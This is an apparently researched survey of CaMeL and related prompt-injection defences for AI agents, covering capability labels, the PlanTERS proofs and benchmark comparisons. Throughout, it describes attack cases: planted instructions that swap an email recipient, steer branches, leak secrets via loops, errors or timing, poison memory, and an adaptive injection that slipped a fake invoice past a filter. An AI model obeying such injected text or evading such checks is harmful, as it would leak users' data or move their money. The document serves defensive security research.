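CaMeL extends a design that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The design splits an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model with no tools reads that content instead. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tool calls and passes values between the models.

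Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and send $VAR1 to the quarantined model to be summarised. The controller replaces $VAR1 with the email's text, stores the reply as $VAR2, and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email may corrupt the summary, but the model that can call tools never receives that instruction.

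Willison's privileged model could still choose its calls one at a time. But the results give it almost no information, so it loses little by writing all the steps at the start, as CaMeL's planner does.

If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of them and safely pass it to the privileged model. An attacker might make the quarantined model choose the wrong category but can't send the privileged model an instruction this way.

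Willison called his proposal "pretty bad" because he expected it to be complicated to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The text shown to the user is also a risk, because a web address can contain private data and merely displaying an image sends a request to its address. Willison therefore recommended that assistants show links and images only from approved sites.

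### The wrong address for Bob

The CaMeL team found a further gap. Willison acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it was new to him. In the team's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the notes for any AI system to use a different address for Bob. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The privileged model sees only the name of a variable, so it sends the document to the attacker. The user asked for every call in this attack, and the calls run in the right order.

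### The same request in CaMeL

CaMeL's privileged model starts from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and it writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified version might be:

```
notes = get_recent_meeting_notes()
name = query_quarantined_llm("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, str)
address = query_quarantined_llm("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailStr)
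document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The model writes code to handle tool results it has never seen, so the tool descriptions must state the format of each result. AgentDojo's original descriptions leave this out, and in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the formats before CaMeL worked reasonably well. They note that the CaMeL team had done the same. A step-by-step agent doesn't need this information, because it can look at a result before deciding how to use it.

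A custom interpreter then runs the program. It breaks the code into a tree of small operations and carries them out one by one, which lets it apply rules that ordinary Python lacks. CaMeL uses Python because language models write it well, but leaves out parts that make data hard to track. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a program can use branches and simple loops but can't define its own functions or use recursion.

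When the interpreter reaches the third line, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and requires the reply to be an email address. If the model returns a paragraph of instructions instead, the interpreter rejects it. But the attacker's address would pass the type check, since it has the same form as Bob's. The check is weaker still for the document's name, which can be any text.

The interpreter also attaches a capability label to every value. The label has two parts, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe as Sources, where the value came from, and Readers, who may see it. The labels carry over to anything computed from the value. In simple form, if the program computes $y$ from $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, then

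$$\text{Sources}(y) = \bigcup_i \text{Sources}(x_i), \qquad \text{Readers}(y) = \bigcap_i \text{Readers}(x_i).$$

The new value has every source of its inputs, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. Suppose the user and Bob are the only people allowed to read both the notes and the document. The labels are then:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Meeting notes | User, Bob |
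| name | Meeting notes | User, Bob |
| address | Meeting notes | User, Bob |
| document | File storage, meeting notes | User, Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function. The policy receives the tool's name, its inputs and their labels, and returns whether to allow the call and why. The system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy denies.

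A sensible email policy requires the recipient to be among the Readers of everything in the message. The policy denies the call if the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, but if it returns Bob's, the system sends the email without asking the user.

Willison describes a stricter policy based on where the recipient's address came from. Both the real and the false address came from the notes, so their Sources are identical. The assistant has to ask the user in both cases unless Bob is on a list of trusted contacts. The choice of policy affects how often the user has to step in, even when both policies would stop the attack.

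ACE, which plans without seeing the installed apps, also labels data, but it checks the whole program before any app runs. CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, when the interpreter has the actual address. This makes more precise rules possible, such as allowing one named person to see one file.

None of these checks depends on a model's ability to recognise an attack. Even if the quarantined model obeys every injected instruction, the policy still compares the same names and labels. Willison thinks this is CaMeL's main advantage over defences that add another AI model as a detector. He argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, also thought CaMeL seemed to be an important advance.

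### What the program protects and what the labels protect

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to computer screens, distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. The fixed program provides control-flow integrity, while the labels and policies provide data-flow security. The table applies this distinction to Bob's document.

| What the attacker tries | Fixed program | Labels and policies |
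|---|---|---|
| Add a call that deletes files | Prevents it | Not needed |
| Replace Bob's address | No protection | Can deny the call or ask the user |
| Replace the document with a secret one | No protection | Can deny the call if Bob may not read it |
| Replace it with another document Bob may read | No protection | Usually no protection |
| Put false statements in the notes | No protection | No protection |

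Labels record where information came from but not whether it is true, so a malicious calendar invitation could still corrupt the schedule emailed to John Doe.

Branches give an attacker a little more influence. Suppose a program sends a report if a web page describes the project as finished, and a reminder if it doesn't. An attacker who controls the page can decide which message goes out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because the planner wrote both branches before the agent read the page.

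*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives some evidence of how much each of the two protections contributes. It sorts AgentDojo's 144 banking attack cases by whether a program written for the user's task could achieve the attacker's goal. In 97 cases, or two thirds, it could not. For example, an attacker can't steal money through a program that only summarises recent transactions. In the other 47 cases, the program might already contain the call the attacker needed, such as a payment, so the labels were still needed.

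A low attack success rate on the banking test may therefore be due more to the program than to the labels, and the models' own resistance may also contribute. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched off, attacks succeeded in only 3 of 282 runs on the 47 harder cases.

### The team's results on AgentDojo

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The difference is about seven of the 97 tasks. Other researchers have measured larger losses, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks.

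Some commentary gives CaMeL's score as 67%, the figure from the paper's first version. *Google DeepMind Researchers Propose CaMeL* (2025), a news article from the month of publication, repeats it. The team revised the paper in June 2025, and later papers cite 77%. Tallam and Miller still use 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting the design to companies. They attribute many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted data as equally dangerous, but they give no breakdown. Even the undefended agent failed 16% of the tasks.

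Garby and colleagues recount that two attacks succeeded in the team's own evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. The team considers this outside the scope of its defence. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo wrongly scored this as a successful attack because the quotation happened to contain the text it checks for.

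*How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, published by Schmidt Sciences, a funder of the research, states that CaMeL resisted all known prompt injection attacks. That claim is too strong, because false information can still pass through an approved call. The CaMeL team is more careful and says in its paper that prompt injection is not yet solved.

The CaMeL team didn't publish a formal proof that the system is secure, although Singh and Srinivasa describe its security as "provable". Garby and colleagues note that the team called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work. The argument for the security guarantee is based on the system's design, so it depends on whether the interpreter applies the labels correctly.

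### Writing and maintaining policies

Someone has to decide who may receive which data, write those rules as code, and update them when tools or jobs change. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such rules hard to think through and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do it.

The work grows with the number of tools. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody reviews as a whole. They suggest writing the rules in a specialised language such as Rego, where a rule like "share only within the company" can apply to many tools. That could reduce repetition, but the company would still have to decide what the rules should be.

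A policy also checks one call at a time, which makes some requirements hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to end up resolved or passed to specialists. An agent breaks this rule by leaving out a necessary call, so checking each call it does make cannot detect the violation.

Checking at the last moment can also waste work. In another of their examples, an agent investigates an alert and then disconnects the affected computer. The disconnection requires approval from the incident response team. If the program has no step for getting approval, CaMeL detects this only when it reaches the disconnection call, after the whole investigation.

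Nikolaou and colleagues' remedy, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of possible states and uses a model checker, a tool that searches the map for any path that breaks a rule. The approval rule becomes

$$\text{Always}\big(\text{isolated}(host) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(host)\big).$$

If the checking tool finds a path that disconnects a computer without approval, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which rewrites the program. None of the program's tool calls have run at that point, so the feedback contains no untrusted observations. The check can't determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for any number and may reject some safe programs. CaMeL must still check rules that depend on actual values, such as whether a particular person may read a file, at each call.

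### Approval fatigue

Users who are asked for approval too often stop reading the requests. In 2023, when human approval was the best available defence against prompt injection, Willison predicted that users would click "OK" as fast as possible. He also pointed out that having to approve every action would defeat the purpose of an assistant. The CaMeL team acknowledges the risk that users of its own design will stop reading requests too.

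Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

CaMeL can limit approval requests to the calls that need them. A request can also be more informative than a general warning, because the labels show where a doubtful value came from. For example, "Send the budget to this address, which came from the meeting notes?" gives the user a reason to check the address. The AgentDojo scores don't measure whether people would catch more attacks this way, so finding out would require experiments with users.

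Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk:

- The assistant could read public or openly shared information after a basic check.
- Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data.
- Emails, payments and other actions that are hard to undo would need the full policy check and a stronger form of approval.

Tallam and Miller suggest that such levels could preserve over 90% of legitimate work, but they cite a general US government guide to access control for that figure, not a test of agents. The lowest level also needs care, because a read-only web request can leak private data, the same weakness as in IPIGuard. The proposal is a reasonable way to reduce interruptions, but they report no experiment showing how many interruptions it would remove or how many attacks it would let through.

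### Extra model calls

Like IPIGuard, CaMeL uses more tokens than an undefended agent. On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). It would therefore cost nearly three times as much, ignoring discounts for cached text. The comparison omits tool descriptions, which a step-by-step agent rereads before every call, so the true gap in input tokens may be smaller.

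Some of the additional calls are to the quarantined model, and others are to the planner, which has to write a new program when one fails. Tallam and Miller estimate that processing ten emails could add more than ten seconds, assuming one or two seconds for each call. Running the calls in parallel, as LLMCompiler does, could avoid most of that delay.

A smaller model can do the quarantined work, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. The CaMeL team notes that this model could run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the planner would then see the user's request but not the emails and files the agent reads. A step-by-step agent lacks this privacy advantage because its main model reads everything.

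Tallam and Miller propose three further savings:

- The system could reuse programs for common requests.
- Ordinary code could replace the quarantined model where data already has a fixed format. This would improve security too, because ordinary code doesn't follow instructions hidden in a file.
- The quarantined model could process many documents in one call, such as 100 receipts. This would weaken security, because a malicious receipt could then alter the amounts taken from all the others.

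The company reports that reusing programs and replacing model calls with code cut token use and waiting time by up to half. Those figures come from internal tests that it doesn't describe, so they show only what it hopes to save.

### When the instructions are in the data

Like other systems that fix the plan in advance, CaMeL struggles when the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list or follow the instructions in a file, because the steps are in untrusted data that the planner must not read.

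A planner can get around the restriction by writing a program in which untrusted data determines which tool runs. One AgentDojo banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program that had one branch for each available tool and used the file's contents to select which to run. This technically preserved control-flow integrity because the planner had written every branch in advance, but whoever wrote the file could choose any tool. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies switched off.

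A fixed program therefore restricts the agent only as much as its branches do. With the policies on, calls can still be blocked based on their labels, but then the agent can't do what the user asked. Paying a bill in a file raises the same problem, because the amount and the account number are untrusted, so a strict policy must refuse the payment or ask the user.

Garby and colleagues offer a compromise called endorsement, in which the program marks a particular untrusted value as trusted. The planner must decide this before the agent reads any untrusted data. The risk is small when few values are possible and much larger for a value such as an account number. If an agent sorts emails into four categories and uses the result as a subject line, an attacker can choose among only four subjects, or two bits of information. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs of their own agent. In both, the user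 had told the agent to follow a file when making a payment. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and labels cannot show that a bill is false when the user has told the agent to trust it.

Less obvious gaps in a plan also cause failures. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures of CaMeL agents in their tests came from committing to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes a result showed that the agent needed another call, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases, an agent asked another for equipment readings from a certain period and received readings from a nearby period instead. The program had no step to compare the dates, so it continued with the wrong data.

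### Leaks through loops, errors and timing

Labels follow data as it passes from one value to the next, but information can also leak through a program's visible behavior, a route known as a side channel.

Loops can leak private information. Suppose a program fetches the same public web page once for every payment in a private bank account. The requests contain nothing private, but the website's owner can count them and learn the number of payments. Errors can leak information too. If a program stops whenever a balance is below a certain amount, anyone waiting for its next message can infer that the balance is low when the message doesn't arrive. Timing can also leak information if a program takes longer to process some private values than others.

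The team's main remedy is a STRICT mode, in which the labels also follow control flow. If a private balance decides whether a branch runs, the interpreter treats the calls inside the branch as derived from the balance. A policy can then deny an email whose text is harmless but whose existence would reveal the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms that labels that follow only data are not enough for every plan, and notes that STRICT mode is meant to stop leaks through control flow. Because more values count as private or untrusted in this mode, the system denies more calls or asks the user more often.

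Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can still miss a leak through a branch that doesn't run. For example, a program might set a variable "low" to true, then change it to false if a private balance is above $1,000. If the balance is $1,000 or less, the change is skipped and the interpreter never marks the variable as private. A later step that depends on the variable can then reveal to others that the balance is low. One fix is to examine the program before running it and label every variable that a branch could change, whether or not the branch runs.

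Tallam and Miller suggest several more remedies. Limiting the number of repetitions would reduce how much a loop can reveal. With a limit of seven, an observer can distinguish at most eight possibilities, or three bits. The program could also combine many small requests into one. To avoid leaks through errors, tools could return failures as ordinary values, so that the program continues in the same way. To reduce leaks through timing, the system could make sensitive operations always take as long as the slowest case, or add random delays. These techniques are established in other areas of security, but Tallam and Miller don't report testing them in CaMeL, and waiting for the slowest case would make an already slow system slower.

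An attacker who can only plant text in an email or web page can't write a program that leaks private data. The planner would have to produce one by chance from a request that mixes private data with something the attacker can observe. The danger is greater if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious phrases and links, but CaMeL was meant to avoid this kind of detection. They say simple filters stop fewer than 30% of new attack strategies.

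### Where the labels go missing

CaMeL's planner is not completely isolated from what happens during a run, because it receives an error message when a program fails and then writes a new one. This retry loop sits outside the interpreter, so the labels don't cover it. CaMeL censors error messages to limit what they can reveal, but Garby and colleagues point out that censorship gives no formal guarantee. One failure may reveal only one bit, such as whether a policy blocked a call, but repeated failures can reveal much more.

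Garby and colleagues' own agent avoids this by running and repairing its program on made-up data before running it on the real accounts. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't allow retries, so some tasks fail that a second attempt might have completed.

Garby and colleagues also found an ordinary bug in CaMeL's interpreter. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the interpreter could treat the result as trusted. Such bugs are easy to fix once found, but a design that relies on labels needs every operation in the language to handle those labels correctly.

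Labels can also disappear when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a second agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and asked a third to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. Each agent followed its own program correctly, but the coordinator's program put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the entire request as trusted and added a call that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

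The fix was to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator's request can no longer contain anything that came from a tool. The summary is sent as a labelled variable that the third agent's planner can use by name but can't read, as Willison's privileged model did with $VAR1.

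## PlanTERS: machine-checked proofs about agents with fixed plans

The CaMeL team argued that its design is secure but did not prove it formally. Brijesh Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, has since proved results about small, simplified agents that follow fixed plans. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) presents the framework, PlanTERS. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified its theorems.

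### Why the classical standard rejects useful agents

Noninterference is a standard for protecting secrets that dates from 1982. It requires that an attacker see exactly the same thing in any two runs of a system that differ only in a secret.

Suppose Alice has an assistant that answers meeting requests by sending her calendar. A stranger who asks for a meeting gets one reply if Alice is free on Tuesday and another if she is busy. The assistant therefore violates noninterference even when nobody is attacking it.

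One remedy is to write a policy for each task that lists what the agent may release, and another is to keep noninterference but allow marked exceptions. Garby and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem for every program in their agent language, including programs that a model writes during a run. They also proved that the exception made when a program endorses untrusted data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. PlanTERS takes its exceptions from the plan, so it needs no separate list of them.

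### Leaks that the plan already has

Dongol's standard, relative security, compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, software that allows or denies each tool call and each attempt to read untrusted content. The reference agent's model reads emails and web pages as data but never obeys instructions in them. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

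A leak takes two runs to show. Let $\text{Act}(r)$ be the content the attacker supplies in run $r$, $\text{Obs}(r)$ what the attacker sees, and $\text{Sec}(r)$ the secrets. Runs $r_1$ and $r_2$ form a leak if

$$\text{Act}(r_1) = \text{Act}(r_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Obs}(r_1) \neq \text{Obs}(r_2).$$

The attacker did the same thing both times and saw different results, so the results reveal something about the secrets. For every such pair, relative security requires two runs of the reference agent, $\hat{r}_1$ and $\hat{r}_2$, that also form a leak, each with the same secrets as the corresponding real run, $\text{Sec}(\hat{r}_i) = \text{Sec}(r_i)$. The attacker must supply the same content in both reference runs, but this content can differ from what the real agent received.

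The idea comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor guesses which branch of a program will run and starts on it early. A wrong guess can leave traces that reveal secrets, as in the Spectre attacks. In *Relative Security*, Derrick, Dongol and colleagues (2025) ask whether this guessing leaks anything that would not leak without it. They count one example program as secure because the value exposed by a wrong guess would also be exposed in an ordinary run if the attacker chose a different input.

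The comparison needs a plan fixed in advance so that the reference agent has something to run. The plan defines what the agent would have done if it had read the attacker's text without obeying it. A step-by-step agent has no separate record of this.

### Four small agents

PlanTERS assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. In the basic version, the model obeys by making one extra tool call between two steps of the plan. An executor that runs only the planned calls would prevent this, but some systems give the plan to a model that can still call tools.

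The leaky summariser has a plan with no tool calls that send anything:

```
secret  = read_from_user()
mail    = read_from_inbox()
summary = summarise(mail)
```

The attacker's email tells the model to fetch a page from the attacker's website and attach the secret, such as an account number, to the request. If the model obeys, two runs with the same email and different account numbers produce different requests. The reference agent makes no requests, so it cannot reproduce this leak, and the agent is insecure.

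The fenced summariser has the same plan and receives the same email, but its monitor removes the fetch tool when the agent reads the inbox. The model still tries to call the tool as the email instructs, but the monitor denies the call, so the attacker sees nothing and the agent is secure.

In the meeting-reply example, the plan reads Alice's calendar and an email, then sends the calendar if the email is a meeting request. The attacker's email is not a meeting request, but it contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the model follows it. The reference agent would ignore that email, but would send the same calendar in response to a genuine meeting request. The agent therefore satisfies relative security, since the attacker could have obtained the calendar by sending such a request. Alice would need a different plan to keep her calendar from strangers.

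The reset code agent works the same way, except that it also reads a password reset code. The attacker asks for a meeting and adds an instruction to include the code. No email can make the reference agent send the code, so the reset code agent is insecure.

The last two agents show how to use the definition. A developer can check what the plan reveals when the model ignores injections, for example only the calendar. If the agent is relatively secure, the plan reveals no more than that when the model obeys injections.

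### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that revokes tools when untrusted content arrives. The main theorem of PlanTERS states that every plan is relatively secure under these conditions:

- The monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted content.
- Nothing gives those tools back, including later input from the user.
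- Each injection causes a single call, and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing can't depend on a secret.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see which calls the monitor denies.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Whenever the model's context contains untrusted text, the monitor already denies the tools an injection could use. If the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it while the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents do the same thing, so the attacker receives the same messages in the same order. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can also measure timing.

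The ban on restoring tools is a problem for agents that handle one request after another. In one example, an agent reads a report each day, and each new report restores its email tool. The previous day's email is still in the model's context, so the model follows its instructions and sends the new report to the attacker. The solution is to restore tools only when the agent starts a new session that clears the context. For a loop like this, the theorem also assumes that the model eventually stops following injections, since otherwise the plan would never continue.

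A new session is fresh only if no untrusted content carries over from earlier ones. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, a malicious page made the model store an instruction in its long-term memory, which later conversations loaded. PlanTERS treats such memory as untrusted content, so loading it triggers the fence again.

The single-call condition also matters because an injection that can run a small program might copy a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. The plan itself then makes the leaking call, so the fence allows it. For injected programs, the theorem requires a sandbox that discards their changes to the plan's variables and a fence that covers their reads as well as their calls.

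### When to raise the fence

Three more agents set up the fence themselves, using a planned call that locks their tools. The early-fence agent makes this call before reading the attacker's email and is secure against every injection in the model. The late-fence agent reads the email and then a secret before making the call, so an injection can send the secret while the tools are still unlocked.

The middle fence locks after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret. Private data can still leak, because the agent's memory may already hold some from before the plan began, and an injection can send that data out before the fence locks.

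Developers still have a reason to delay the lock, because the fence also stops the plan's own calls to the revoked tools. In a 2025 attack on agents connected to GitHub, someone posted an issue on a public repository with instructions for the agent to publish private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Revoking the pull-request tool when the agent reads an issue stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from proposing a fix for the issue.

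### Approving a tool or an exact call

Human approval can replace a fence, but the result depends on what the user approves. If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injection can make the agent email a secret before it sends the planned reply. The monitor then allows the email containing the secret and blocks the reply, because the approval covered only one email.

If the user approves the exact message instead, the monitor denies any injected call that differs from it. An identical injected call goes through, but the attacker receives only what the user had agreed to send. The monitor then denies the plan's own later call as a duplicate. If the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions, the agent sends every approved reply and nothing else.

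Exact approval can still leak information through timing. An injection could tell the model to send "yes" immediately. If the approved reply is "yes", it arrives one step early, and an attacker who can see that learns the reply before it was due.

### How much the proofs establish

PlanTERS has about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL and analyzes 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the results for the other six depend on assumptions such as whether the attacker can see denied calls. Dongol generated the theorems and proofs with help from Claude Code, running Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Isabelle checks that each conclusion follows from the definitions, whoever wrote the proof, but it can't check whether the definitions describe real agents accurately.

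*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* calls the agents litmus tests for the definitions, and some of its findings that an agent is secure cover only one or two specific attacks. For example, one agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's web address. It is secure against an email that asks for the attacker's site and against one that asks for the newsletter. A cleverer injection could tell the model to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's site otherwise. The monitor blocks the request to the attacker's site, so anyone who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0.

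The guarantee also assumes a correct plan written by a trusted planner. If the plan itself sends a password to a stranger, the reference agent sends it too, so the agent still satisfies relative security. The theorem doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the call, such as search engines, so it leaves out much of what agents do.

An agent can be secure in this sense without being useful, since a monitor that refused every call would also be secure. In an example based on CaMeL's capability labels, the agent uses Alice's private notes and an incoming email to write a reply. The reply therefore counts as private, and the monitor blocks it. No injection can leak the notes, but the agent can't send a legitimate reply either.

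Relative security can also be too permissive. Suppose a plan lets anyone guess a secret code and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the whole code. An attacker could tell any two possible codes apart by submitting one of them as a guess to the reference agent, so relative security accepts the injection, even though it reveals in one reply what would otherwise take many guesses. PlanTERS includes a stricter version that rejects the injection by fixing the reference agent's input before the secret is known. Agents that satisfy the fence theorem also meet the stricter version.

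### Harmful acts that leak nothing

Relative security covers leaks but not other harm. An assistant that answers every email with Alice's calendar still counts as secure if an injection makes it reply twice, because the second copy reveals nothing new. An unauthorised payment would also count as secure if it revealed nothing new.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, adds a standard for actions. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can make it do only what the reference agent could also do given the same trusted inputs. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice. An injection that adds a second payment violates relative integrity, because no invoice could make the reference agent pay twice. But an attacker could change the payee by writing a different name on the invoice, so relative integrity allows an injection that does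 the same and doesn't protect the user from a false invoice.

Dongol also defines relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The table gives the verdicts for four cases before any fix.

| Case | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: a bill tells the agent to make an extra payment | Holds | Fails | Fails |
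| EchoLeak: an email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot put private data in an image's address | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| GitHub Copilot: a comment in code makes the agent turn off approvals and run a command | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Support desk: an email persuades the model that a customer has proved their identity | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The fence theorem extends to all three standards, so a fence fixes every case in the table, but it also stops the agent from paying the real bill or answering a real customer. A list of approved payees would allow the agent to pay the real bill and block payments to a stranger, but it would not stop a second payment to a company on the list.

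The support desk shows why a third standard is necessary. An honest email with the right credentials gets one customer's order details, but the injected email can get any customer's. Similarly, in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard accounts with secret codes, the input "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts that used 36 different codes. The support desk can prevent this by having the model only extract the credentials from the email and having ordinary code check them.

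## Independent tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo and AgentDyn

The PlanTERS proofs assume that the planner writes a correct plan. How often a model does so has to be measured, and several groups ran CaMeL in 2026 to compare it with other defences. Injected instructions almost never hijacked CaMeL, as its own team had also found. But it completed far fewer tasks than the team had reported, and on a newer test set called AgentDyn it completed none. All of these groups had built rival defences, so the details of each test matter as much as the scores.

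### Three tests with GPT-4o-mini

*SecureClaw* comes from the Technical University of Berlin, and its main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers connected CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo through an adapter. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, while the paper's own defense, also called SecureClaw, let four through. SecureClaw has a separate program check each action. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw and 68 for an undefended agent.

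Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got nearly the same result in *AGENTSYS*. Their system, AgentSys, passes tool results to isolated helper agents. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences, including their own, ROPE, on 57 of AgentDojo's tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Test | Undefended (%) | CaMeL (%) | Testers' own system (%) |
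|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 70.1 | 29.9 | 60.8 |
| Wen and colleagues | 63.5 | 30.0 | 64.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | 66.7 | 26.3 | 59.6 |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL in any of the three tests with this model. The agreement on utility is weaker evidence than fully independent results would be, because the last two papers come from overlapping teams at Washington University in St. Louis. Members of those teams also built the AgentDyn benchmark and DRIFT, another rival defence.

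Attacks reduce an undefended agent's utility but have little effect on CaMeL's. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the undefended agent's utility fell from 63.5% to 48.3% under attack, while CaMeL's was 33.4%, slightly higher than without attacks, probably by chance. CaMeL therefore trailed by 15 points under attack, compared with 34 points without attacks. The undefended agent also carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of cases.

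CaMeL also used the most tokens of the defences whose token use Wen and colleagues report. It used 6.09 million in total, compared with 2.37 million for DRIFT, 2.60 million for Progent, 3.25 million for AgentSys and 0.82 million for the undefended agent. CaMeL used more than seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent overall, and over ten times as many per completed task.

In the earlier comparison with GPT-4o, CaMeL used less than three times as many tokens on the median task. The difference may arise because a weaker planner writes more faulty programs and so needs more retries. A few tasks with many retries would also raise the total but barely change the median.

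### Five models and an adaptive attacker

Ma and colleagues ran the CaMeL team's code and policies with five models. They left out AgentDojo's office tasks because the long documents confused the agents. In over half of those cases, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

Their main contribution is an adaptive attack in which Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the success rate of each earlier injection, proposes an explanation, and writes a new injection. It repeats this six times for each target without being shown the agent or its defence. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter that deletes suspicious sentences, from zero to 28%.

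In one example, AgentDojo's standard injection hides a message to the AI assistant inside a bill, and the PIGuard filter removes most of it. The attacker got past the filter by rewriting the injection as an ordinary-looking invoice with a notice that the payee's account had changed, and the agent paid the attacker.

Adapting the attack hardly helped against CaMeL. Each cell in the table below gives the result for the undefended agent, then for CaMeL. The middle columns show how many tasks each agent completed without an attack, converted from the published percentages, and the last column shows the success rate of the adaptive attack.

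| Model | Banking (of 16) | Slack (of 21) | Travel (of 20) | All (of 57) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 → 7 | 16 → 6 | 13 → 2 | 38 → 15 | 52.4 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 → 7 | 20 → 9 | 14 → 14 | 44 → 30 | 8.7 → 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 → 6 | 17 → 5 | 12 → 5 | 36 → 16 | 34.7 → 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 15 → 6 | 20 → 4 | 16 → 12 | 51 → 22 | 16.5 → 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 → 7 | 20 → 5 | 11 → 11 | 40 → 23 | 1.8 → 0.5 |

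The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were all in travel booking. Some may be false positives, like the quoted hotel reviews in the CaMeL team's own evaluation.

False data is a more serious gap in CaMeL's defense. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that falsify data instead of giving instructions. They succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent. This result is consistent with the known limits of CaMeL's labels.

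Most of CaMeL's loss in utility came from Slack tasks. Across the five models, it completed 103 fewer tasks than the undefended agents, and 64 of those were Slack tasks. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the same number of travel tasks with CaMeL as without it.

The kind of request may explain part of this pattern. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user's request leaves to outside content. In 18 of the 21 Slack tasks, the user names the action but the agent has to find some detail, such as a recipient, in what it reads. The request to invite Dora is one example. In 13 of the 20 travel tasks, the request leaves nothing open.

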